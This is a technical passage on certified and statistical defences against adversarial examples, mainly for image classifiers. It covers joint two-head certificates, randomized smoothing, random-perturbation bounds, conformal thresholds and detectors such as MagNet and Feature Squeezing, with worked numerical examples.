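Smoothing could also provide a joint certificate for two heads. The derivation below does not come from a published paper. Run both heads on many noisy copies of the received input, and accept a label y only if both heads give it on more than half of the copies. Let q be the share of copies on which the heads agree on some other label. By the same worst-case argument, q stays below one half for every input within

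$$R_{\text{joint}}=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

Within this radius, the smoothed pair can reject an input but can't accept it with any label other than y. If the pair labelled the original input correctly, y is the true label.

This rule works better when the heads make different errors. Suppose each head outputs "cat" on 20% of noisy copies of a dog image, but both do so on only 5%. The radius within which "cat" can't reach a majority is 0.84σ for either head alone and 1.64σ for the pair.

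The method only requires running the heads, so the jumps in KoALA's count head are not a problem. The guarantee would still cover only a small l-infinity radius, as with any Gaussian smoothing. KoALA is fine-tuned on clean images, so its heads may rarely agree on noisy ones, and the smoothed pair would then reject almost every input.

### Certificates against random perturbations

A different kind of certificate treats the perturbation itself as random. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues study harmless changes to the prompts of language models, such as typing errors and different formatting. If n coordinates change independently by at most c each, their bound on the change in an output, for all m inputs in a given set, is

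$$C+c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\varphi)}.$$

C bounds the average shift that the perturbations cause, and γ is the output's Lipschitz constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − φ over the random changes.

A guarantee against random changes can fail against an attacker, who chooses the changes deliberately. For example, suppose a linear margin depends on 3,072 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01. The budget is 2/255, and random changes are equally likely to be positive or negative, so C is zero. For one input and φ = 0.1%, the formula limits the change in the margin to 0.017, if γ is the Lipschitz constant with respect to l1 distance. A clean margin of 0.05 therefore survives random changes with a probability of at least 99.9%. But an attacker who lowers every pixel value by the full budget reduces the margin by 0.24, and lowering every value by just 0.42/255 is enough to reduce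 it to zero.

Random changes to an input mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker's changes all push in the same direction. A classifier can therefore be very likely to withstand random noise and still be certain to fail under attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because the defender adds the random noise, and the guarantee covers every perturbation the attacker could choose.

### Comparison with a joint certificate

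| Method | What it guarantees | Perturbations covered | Assumptions | False alarm rate | Can it be checked on a received input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint certificate | The heads never share a wrong label | All within the budget | Both heads label the original correctly | No limit | Yes, if the verifier finishes |
| Conformal threshold | Few clean inputs are rejected | None | New clean inputs resemble the calibration set | At most α on average | No, it describes a rate |
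| Two-sample test with permutations | Few clean batches are flagged | None | Clean batches resemble the reference set | At most α per batch | No, it describes a rate |
| Randomized smoothing | The majority label stays the same | All within an l2 radius | The estimated vote share is not too high | No limit | Yes, with many passes |
| Random-perturbation certificate | Outputs probably change little | Random changes only | The changes follow the assumed distribution | Does not apply | Only for inputs in the set it covers |

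Smoothing, too, guarantees a correct label only if the majority label of the original input was correct.

A conformal threshold can supply the missing limit on false alarms. One would compute the certified joint radius around each clean calibration input and use these radii to set a threshold. The detector would then reject any input whose radius is below the threshold. With α = 5%, it would reject at most 5% of new clean inputs on average. Every accepted input would also have a joint certificate at the threshold radius.

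The drawback is that the defender cannot choose the perturbation budget, because the data determine it. Requiring AD-CERT's network to certify every accepted picture at 2/255 could reject up to 34.9% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so limiting false alarms to 5% would probably require a much smaller budget.

### When statistical detectors are useful

Statistical detectors are easy to add to large networks, for which certificates are hardest to obtain. MagNet uses only the classifier's outputs, and A⁴D does not use the classifier at all. A detector may also be the only option, as when the defender has no access to the classifier and so can neither retrain nor certify it. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) study this case in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*. They combine existing detectors, each trained against a different attack, and weight them separately for each input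 to limit the worst-case loss across those attacks.

Granese and colleagues also bound the error on a new type of attack. The bound is the error on known attacks plus twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the known and new attacks assign to any set of pictures. If some set contains 60% of the new attacked pictures but only 5% of the known ones, the added term alone is at least 1.1. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is useful only for new attacks that closely resemble known ones.

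Statistical detectors can also catch perturbations outside a certificate's fixed budget. On CIFAR-10, Feature Squeezing caught at least 98% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. A certificate for an l-infinity budget of 8/255 does not cover such changes. Larger perturbations also tend to be easier to detect. When the l2 budget of an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 increased from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of attacked pictures that MagNet rejected or labelled correctly rose from 76% to 83%. A detector could therefore complement a certificate that covers only small changes, although the false alarms of the two would add up.

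The main argument against relying on statistical detectors is that many of them failed once attackers took them into account.
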